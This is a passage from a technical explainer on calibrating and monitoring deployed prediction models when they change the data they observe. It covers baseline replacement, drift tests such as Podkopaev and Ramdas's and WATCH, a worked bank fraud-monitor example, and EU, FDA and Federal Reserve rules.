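
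### Retraining, fixing and then calibrating

Mahrous and Di Pietro separate the search for a good model from the choice of a threshold. The operator retrains repeatedly until the model is close to a stable one, then freezes it, deploys it, collects a fresh sample and calibrates the threshold on that sample alone. In one version, the frozen model is an average of the models from the later rounds, which reduces the noise from retraining on limited data.

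Their transfer theorem gives the coverage this achieves. Let $L$ be the sensitivity of the data, measured by total variation distance, and suppose the fixed model is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the stable one. If $L$ is below 1, then under the data that the stable model would produce,

$$\text{coverage}\;\ge\;1-\alpha-L\varepsilon.$$

The fresh sample comes from the fixed model's own data, so coverage on those data is at least $1-\alpha$ by the ordinary counting argument. The stable model's data are at most $L\varepsilon$ away in total variation, so by the earlier bound, coverage on them is at least $1-\alpha-L\varepsilon$. With $L=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.04$, the loss in coverage is at most 2 percentage points. The theorem gives no guarantee during the retraining, when the operator has not yet calibrated, whereas Li and colleagues' guarantee applies from the first round.

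### The sample cost of feedback

Feedback magnifies errors, which makes it harder to get close to the stable model. In the lending example where the default rate was 10% plus half the predicted rate, retraining settled at 20%. If the lender overestimates the 10% by one point, its estimate of the stable rate is two points too high. If the default rate included nine tenths of the predicted rate instead of half, the same error would make the estimate ten points too high.

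In general, an error grows by a factor of $1/(1-L)$. Statistical errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size, so Mahrous and Di Pietro find that the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(1-L)^2}.$$

This is 4 times as many cases at $L=0.5$ and 100 times as many at $L=0.9$. In the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Their algorithm for models without a smooth, strongly convex loss may need a number of cases proportional to $1/(1-L)^3$, which is 8 times as many at $L=0.5$ and 1,000 times as many at $L=0.9$.

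The multiples describe how the number of cases needed grows with feedback and are not exact budgets. In simulations with $L$ up to 0.7, the number of cases needed to bring the miss rate within 2 points of its target roughly followed $107/(1-L)^2+97$. That gives 204 cases without feedback and 525 at $L=0.5$. The increase is 2.6 times, less than the fourfold rise in $1/(1-L)^2$, because the 97 cases in the formula do not depend on feedback.

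They also tested the method on the credit dataset that Li and colleagues had used, with an artificial rule for how borrowers alter their features. As the alterations grew, the coverage of ranges calibrated on the old data fell well below the 90% target. The new method's ranges kept coverage close to 90% but became much wider. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retraining, because the method also used fresh calibration data and the alternative did not. Fresh data alone would have restored coverage for whichever model was in use.

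### When feedback is too strong

No method can guarantee both valid coverage and informative ranges at the stable model for every system with $L\ge1$. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove this by comparing two situations that look almost identical. In both, the model is a single predicted probability. Except near 0 and 1, the true probability is slightly above the prediction in one situation and slightly below it in the other.

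Suppose the difference is 0.01 percentage points each way. At a prediction of 50%, the true probability is 50.01% in one case and 49.99% in the other. With 5,000 outcomes the standard error is 0.7 points, so the operator can't tell the two cases apart. Yet the stable prediction is 99.99% in the first case and 0.01% in the second, so a useful prediction at the stable point has to be "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. In a simulation of this size, the method nearly always reported only that either outcome was possible.

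This is consistent with Perdomo's proof that accurate prediction is always possible, because a forecast of 50% can be perfectly accurate without ruling out either outcome.

The impossibility result means that every method fails in some situation with $L\ge1$, though a given method may still work in many others. Mahrous and Di Pietro sometimes make the stronger claim that valid coverage is impossible in this range. An operator who measures a sensitivity of 1.2 no longer has a general guarantee, but ordinary calibration may still work.

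The result also applies only to the stable model, which an operator does not have to use. Suppose a default rate rises by 1.2 points for every point in the prediction, so that repeated retraining would diverge. A lender who keeps the prediction at 15% still faces a single default rate, say 16%. The lender can measure that rate from new outcomes, and "no default" will be right 84% of the time. The first half of the transfer theorem's proof covers this case and places no condition on $L$.

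An operator who keeps the model fixed therefore needs only fresh calibration data, collected after people have finished responding to the model. The total variation bound gives the most coverage the operator could lose by collecting the data earlier. When the demand forecast moved from 0 to 0.6, the distance between the old and new distributions was about 0.12, and each week a quarter of the data that still reflected the old forecast shifted to the new one. After four weeks, 32% of the data still reflected the old forecast, so calibrating then could reduce coverage by at most 3.8 percentage points. After 11 weeks, the maximum loss is 0.5 points. For the 1% threshold in that example, the actual loss at four weeks was only 0.2 points.

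A model that is kept fixed may predict less accurately than a retrained one. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating the sensitivity in a pilot and, if it is 1 or more, reducing the model's influence on decisions. If the lender halved the extra interest it charges for each point of predicted risk, each point might raise the default rate by 0.6 points instead of 1.2, and repeated retraining would converge.

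### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the operator must know | Labels needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal calibration on old data | That the data have not changed, or a limit on how far they have moved | One sample from before the launch | Target coverage, less the total variation distance |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Nothing about the data | Every outcome, promptly | Target coverage on average over a long period |
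| Performative Risk Control | A safe starting threshold and a limit on people's response | A new sample for every step, including cases the current threshold holds back | Loss at or below the target at every step, with a chosen probability |
| Retraining, then calibrating | That the sensitivity is below 1 and retraining converges | A new sample for every round and one for calibration | Target coverage at the stable model, less $L\varepsilon$ |
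| Fixed model, fresh calibration | That people have finished responding | One sample from after the response | Target coverage until something else changes |

For most monitors, the method in the last row is the simplest choice, provided the operator can leave the model unchanged for long enough. It needs one sample and no estimate of sensitivity. Performative Risk Control suits a threshold that triggers decisions about people, where a bad month would do real harm and a safe starting point exists. Adaptive conformal inference suits frequent forecasts with quick outcomes, such as hourly demand. It can also start from a freshly calibrated threshold and adjust it for slow changes that the model didn't cause.

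The guarantees apply to the population as a whole, so a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate overall could have a 5% rate for a group that makes up a tenth of customers. They also cover only the kinds of cases in the calibration sample. A lender that records repayment only for approved borrowers can calibrate a threshold for future approved borrowers, but has no guarantee for the people it turns down. Approving a random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject would bring them into the sample, and inverse propensity weights would correct for their being underrepresented there.

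## When and how to replace a baseline

Recalibrating a monitor on current data gives it an accurate threshold for those data, but someone still has to decide whether they should count as normal. After a fraud-detection model is launched, a month of payments may include some from customers who have got used to the model and some from fraudsters who have learned to evade it. An operator who never replaces the baseline will keep getting false alarms about the customers, but replacing it too readily will stop the monitor from flagging the fraudsters.

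### Fixed, rolling and paired baselines

A fixed baseline is a sample the operator keeps using from one period, such as the month before launch. A rolling baseline consists of the latest data, such as the past 30 days. A paired baseline comes from cases the operator handles at the same time without the model, for example in regions still waiting for it.

Suppose the average payment score rises by 0.02 standard deviations a day, and the monitor raises an alarm when the day's average is more than half a standard deviation from the baseline. A fixed baseline triggers an alarm on day 26, but a rolling baseline covering the previous 30 days never does. The payments in that window are on average 15.5 days old, so the rolling baseline stays 15.5 × 0.02, or 0.31, standard deviations below today's average, even though the average rises by 7.3 standard deviations in a year.

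With a drift of $r$ a day and a window of $w$ days, the gap is $r(w+1)/2$. At $r = 0.02$, a 90-day window would have a gap of 0.91 and trigger an alarm, but it would miss a drift half as fast.

The table shows how each baseline would respond to three large changes, assuming that the model doesn't affect the paired cases.

| Change | Fixed | Rolling | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas shopping | Alarm until January | Alarm at the start and perhaps again in January | No alarm |
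| Customers get used to the model | Lasting alarm | Brief alarm or none | Lasting alarm |
| A fraud ring attacks everywhere | Lasting alarm | Brief alarm or none | No alarm |

A paired baseline removes seasonal effects, but the operator has to withhold some cases from the model. It also fails if fraudsters respond to the model by changing their behavior in both groups, because the groups then change together. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier doesn't require withholding cases and still shows slow drift, but the operator needs a year of data first.

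### Slow contamination

The fraud ring in the earlier example caused a week of extra alarms before the bank's rolling baseline absorbed it. Fraud that grows slowly enough may cause no alarms at all, because each day's fraud becomes part of the baseline for the next. The same can happen without an attacker, as when a sensor gradually wears out.

One defence is to keep a frozen reference, a baseline that automatic updates cannot change, and chart how far the rolling baseline has moved from it. In the example above, the distance passes half a standard deviation on day 41. The operator can tell from the chart that the rolling baseline has shifted, but not what caused the shift.

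Another option is to audit a random sample of the data before they become the baseline. With the bank's original curves, if 1% of the payments in a new baseline are undetected fraud, the threshold rises from 2.33 to 2.67 and the detection rate falls from 75% to 63%. If investigators check 300 random payments and find no fraud, the bank can be 95% confident that the true share is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. The sample has to be random because the contamination consists of cases the monitor no longer flags. Even a random audit can't find fraud that the investigators don't recognise.

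### Testing whether the model has become worse

A comparison of inputs can't show whether a change is harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, instead test whether the model's average loss has risen by more than the operator is willing to tolerate. The operator uses labelled data from before the launch to calculate an upper limit $U$ on the original loss. As labels arrive for live cases, the operator updates a lower limit $L_t$ on the live loss. The monitor raises an alarm when

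$$L_t>U+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.

Suppose the model was wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases before launch. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, a sample of that size put the upper limit on the error rate about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate, which would make it 12.5% here. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off only when the lower limit on the error rate after launch passes 17.5%. A lasting rise to 16% would probably never set it off, even though a 6-point rise exceeds the tolerance if the true original rate was 10%.

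Ordinary confidence limits are unsuitable for this test because they are valid for only one look at the data. In a simulation, the researchers recalculated ordinary limits with a 10% error rate as data arrived, and the limits were wrong at some point in more than 10% of runs. Their test uses wider limits that hold at all times simultaneously, which caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It also works when labels arrive late.

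They tried the test on a network that reads handwritten digits, after distorting the images in several ways. Shifting the digits sideways was the only distortion that consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10-point tolerance, although it looks the least serious to a person.

The test tracks average loss since monitoring began, so when conditions keep changing, a long good period can hide a later decline. If the error rate is 10% for a year and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 219 days to pass 17.5%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test with every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee. With a 5% false alarm rate for each test, false alarms are only guaranteed to be at least 20 cases apart on average.

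The test is also only as reliable as its labels. It would count successful follow-up appointments as model failures, unless the hospital ran it only on patients whose care the model had not influenced. It could also miss defaults caused by a lender's own interest charges, because retraining makes the predictions match those defaults. The lender can detect these defaults by running the same test with defaults themselves as the loss, since the method works with any loss that has an upper limit.

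### Alarms that fade

Some monitors test for change by betting, starting with £1. For each new error, the monitor calculates $p$, the share of errors so far that are at least as large. A simple bet on large errors then multiplies the monitor's money by $1.5-p$. If nothing has changed, every value of $p$ is equally likely and no betting strategy makes a profit on average. The chance of ever reaching £100 is then at most 1%, so the operator can treat £100 as an alarm.

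Suppose the model deteriorates and new errors are larger than about 95% of past ones. Each bet multiplies the money by 1.45, so 13 in a row turn £1 into £125. But the new errors are also added to the record of past errors. Once most of the record comes from after the change, $p$ is again equally likely to take any value, and this bet typically loses about 4% a case. After another 100 cases, little more than £1 is left, though the model is as bad as before.

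Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that shifted data become the "new normal" for a betting monitor. This happens because the bets measure change, whereas the test they propose compares losses with a fixed benchmark. An operator who uses a betting monitor should therefore keep an alarm open until someone has explained it, even if the evidence seems to fade.

In simulations of one betting method, the monitor didn't detect a harmful shift that was present from the first case, because it had no earlier data to compare with. When the shift came after 100 normal cases, the monitor did better but still missed it in many runs. Its results were similar for slow harmful drift and slow harmless drift. A monitor that starts learning on launch day could also miss a shift that is present from the start, because it would have no data on how people behaved before the model.

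### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) refines the betting approach with the aim of ignoring mild changes in inputs. It uses the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis. If more young adults arrive, the hospital doesn't need an alarm, because the model has seen many young patients and their risk is easy to predict. An alarm would be justified if the patient population became much older, or if a new microbe appeared that was especially dangerous to children.

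WATCH runs two betting tests. One looks only at inputs, and the other looks at the model's errors. When the test on inputs detects a change, WATCH begins to weight past errors so that they represent the current mix of cases. If half of past patients were under 40 and 80% of current ones are, each younger patient's error counts 1.6 times and each older patient's 0.4 times. A second model estimates these weights and keeps updating them. An alarm follows only if the errors still look unusual after the weighting. The combination of results suggests a cause:

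| Test on inputs | Test on errors | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Mild change in inputs, which the weights have handled |
| Change | Alarm | Inputs too different from past data for the weights to work |
| No change | Alarm | Change in the relation between inputs and outcomes |

A launch can change both the inputs and their relation to outcomes. WATCH would then give the second diagnosis, and the operator might overlook the change in the relation. An alarm also doesn't prove harm, because unusually small errors can trigger one, as can unusually large ones.

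Once the weighting starts, WATCH stops adding new cases to its record of past errors. Prinster and colleagues do this to save computing time, but it also prevents later errors from being treated as normal. Contamination too gradual for the input test to detect could still enter the record before the weighting starts.

In a test on medical spending data, the mix of people changed harmlessly after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction ranges still contained at least 90% of outcomes. An ordinary betting test raised an alarm anyway, while WATCH narrowed the ranges and raised none. On photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised no alarm for mild changes but did for the most severe.

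To measure speed, the researchers changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three datasets. They compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, allowing each a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. These are the average numbers of cases before detection over 200 runs:

| Dataset | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bike hire | 190 | 603 |
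| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

WATCH raised fewer needless alarms than ordinary betting tests, which were about as fast. It was faster than Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, partly because it has an easier task. WATCH looks for any unexplained change in errors, while their test looks for a rise in how often outcomes fall outside the ranges. Under a looser standard that allowed one false alarm every 20,000 cases on average, WATCH's lead over their test was much smaller on medical spending (102 cases against 111) and disappeared on bike hire (156 against 154).

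Prinster and colleagues later corrected a gap in their general theory. The false-alarm guarantee allows each new case to depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. The setting they tested meets this condition, but a population that reacts to last week's alarms might not. None of their experiments used data that respond to the model.

### A procedure for replacing a baseline

Whether to accept a new baseline depends on what caused the change and whom it affects, so a test alone isn't enough to make the decision. The following procedure combines the methods described so far. Research supports some of the steps individually, and the others are inferred from that research. The sequence as a whole is a proposal that still needs testing.

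| Step | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the old baseline | Someone may later need to measure the total change | Inference from the failures of rolling baselines |
| Record the versions of the model, thresholds and policies | The same people produce different data under another model | Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' results for predictions; inference for policies |
| Wait until the response settles | Early data mix old and new behaviour | Brown and colleagues' theory and simulations |
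| Collect new data with random release | Blocked cases leave no outcomes | Stripe's practice and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' analysis |
| Audit a random sample of labels | Fraud that nobody reports counts as honest | Inference from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' account of fraud labels |
| Run both baselines together | The operator can check what the new one would stop flagging | Inference |
| Have someone other than the model's owner approve the change | The owner benefits from fewer alarms | Inference, and common advice in banking |
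| Set conditions for expiry | Old audits can't guarantee the current error rate | Deng's proof; inference for the particular conditions |

The operator has to start recording data before the launch, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards how people behaved without the model. If the data then changes, the operator should test what caused the change before waiting for the data to settle.

Reviewers should compare each proposed baseline with the first one as well as with the one it replaces. Four replacements that each move the average by 0.2 standard deviations in the same direction add up to 0.8, and a reviewer who saw only the latest step could approve all four. Frequent replacement would then have the same weakness as a rolling window, which can miss gradual drift.

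### One fraud monitor from start to finish

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples handles 100,000 honest payments and 100 frauds a week. Before the launch, it freezes a month of checked payments, the threshold of 2.33, the false-alarm rate of 1% and the detection rate of 75%. It records the new model's version, the score above which the model blocks payments, and how investigators respond to alarms. It launches the model in half of its regions and, from the first day, releases a random 5% of the payments the model blocks.

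False alarms start to rise, but only in the regions with the model, which suggests that the model is responsible. The average honest score there rises by 0.125 standard deviations in the first week, 0.094 in the second and 0.070 in the third. Each rise is three quarters of the one before, so the total should approach 0.5 standard deviations, and about 4% of the change should remain after 11 weeks. The bank leaves the model unchanged for those 11 weeks, then launches it in the remaining regions and waits another 11 weeks for customers there to adjust.

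The bank collects its new data in weeks 23 to 26. The model blocks 600 honest payments and 60 frauds a week, and the bank releases one in 20 of them at random, or about 132 payments in four weeks. About 12 of those are frauds, which cost £1,560 at £130 each. Each released payment counts 20 times in the baseline to represent all the blocked payments. Without the released payments, the baseline would lack the honest payments to which the model gives the highest fraud scores. If those also had the highest monitor scores, the bank would set the new threshold at 2.65 instead of 2.83, and 1.6% of honest payments would trigger an alarm instead of 1%.

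Customers can take two months to dispute a payment, so the labels are not complete until about week 35. Investigators then check 300 random payments from the whole baseline and find no fraud. They also check 300 payments that the bank labelled honest but that scored above 2.83, because payments in that range determine the threshold. Three are fraudulent, which is too small a share to move the threshold much, though thirty would have been a reason to stop and look for a fraud ring.

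The bank now runs both thresholds for four weeks:

| | Before launch | Old threshold, new data | New threshold, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.83 |
| False alarms a week | 1,000 | 3,400 | 1,000 |
| Frauds detected a week | 75 | 37 | 20 |

The old threshold catches 17 more frauds a week than the new one but raises 2,400 more false alarms. That is about 140 extra checks for each extra fraud caught, which is worth the money only if a check costs less than about 93p. To test the estimate, investigators check 300 random payments with scores between the two thresholds. If it is right, they should find about two frauds. Finding ten would suggest that fraudsters had moved into that range.

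The bank can accept the honest customers' new habits as normal because they are harmless. The fall in detection from 75% to 20% is harmful, and no threshold can undo it, because honest and fraudulent scores now overlap more. A reviewer outside the fraud team therefore approves the threshold of 2.83 but keeps 75% as the benchmark for detection. The team has to look for new features that separate the two groups again.

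The approval lapses after six months, or sooner if the bank changes the model, its blocking score or the payment page. It also lapses if the average score of audited honest payments moves by 0.2 standard deviations, since an increase of that size would raise the false alarm rate to about 1.7%.

The whole process takes about nine months, so a bank that retrains its model every month would never finish it. It could keep running some payments through an older model as a paired baseline, or use an adaptive threshold and chart how far that threshold is from a frozen reference. Neither option gives the bank a settled baseline, but both show the total change.

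### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to describing the problem. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement doesn't clearly cover a model that stays fixed while its users adapt, although the article also calls for resilience to errors that arise when a system interacts with people. It requires measures against manipulation of training data where appropriate, but doesn't mention a monitor's baseline.

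*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, this includes its interaction with other AI systems, which could cover one firm's model shifting another firm's data. The provider needs a written monitoring plan, but the article does not specify how to choose or replace a baseline. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template.

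Most of these duties have yet to take effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, which applies to the monitoring duty in Article 72. But the rules that define a high-risk system were also postponed, so the monitoring duty seems to have little practical effect until those rules apply. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly.

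The bank's fraud monitor would probably be exempt from these duties. Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that a system whose main purpose is to detect fraud does not count as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines do treat a lender's credit-scoring model as high-risk.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make, how they will test them and what effects they expect. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A hospital or bank could likewise write the conditions for replacing a baseline before it launches a model, when nobody is yet under pressure to silence a noisy monitor. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment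 on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift.

In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends monitoring whether a model still performs as expected when clients, products or markets change. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts with enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get changes made. This is the closest match to the procedure's independent approval. The guidance advises banks to compare a model's outputs with real-world outcomes, but its description of that comparison does not account for outcomes that the model has changed.

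The guidance is not binding, and the Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces that the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including both of these.
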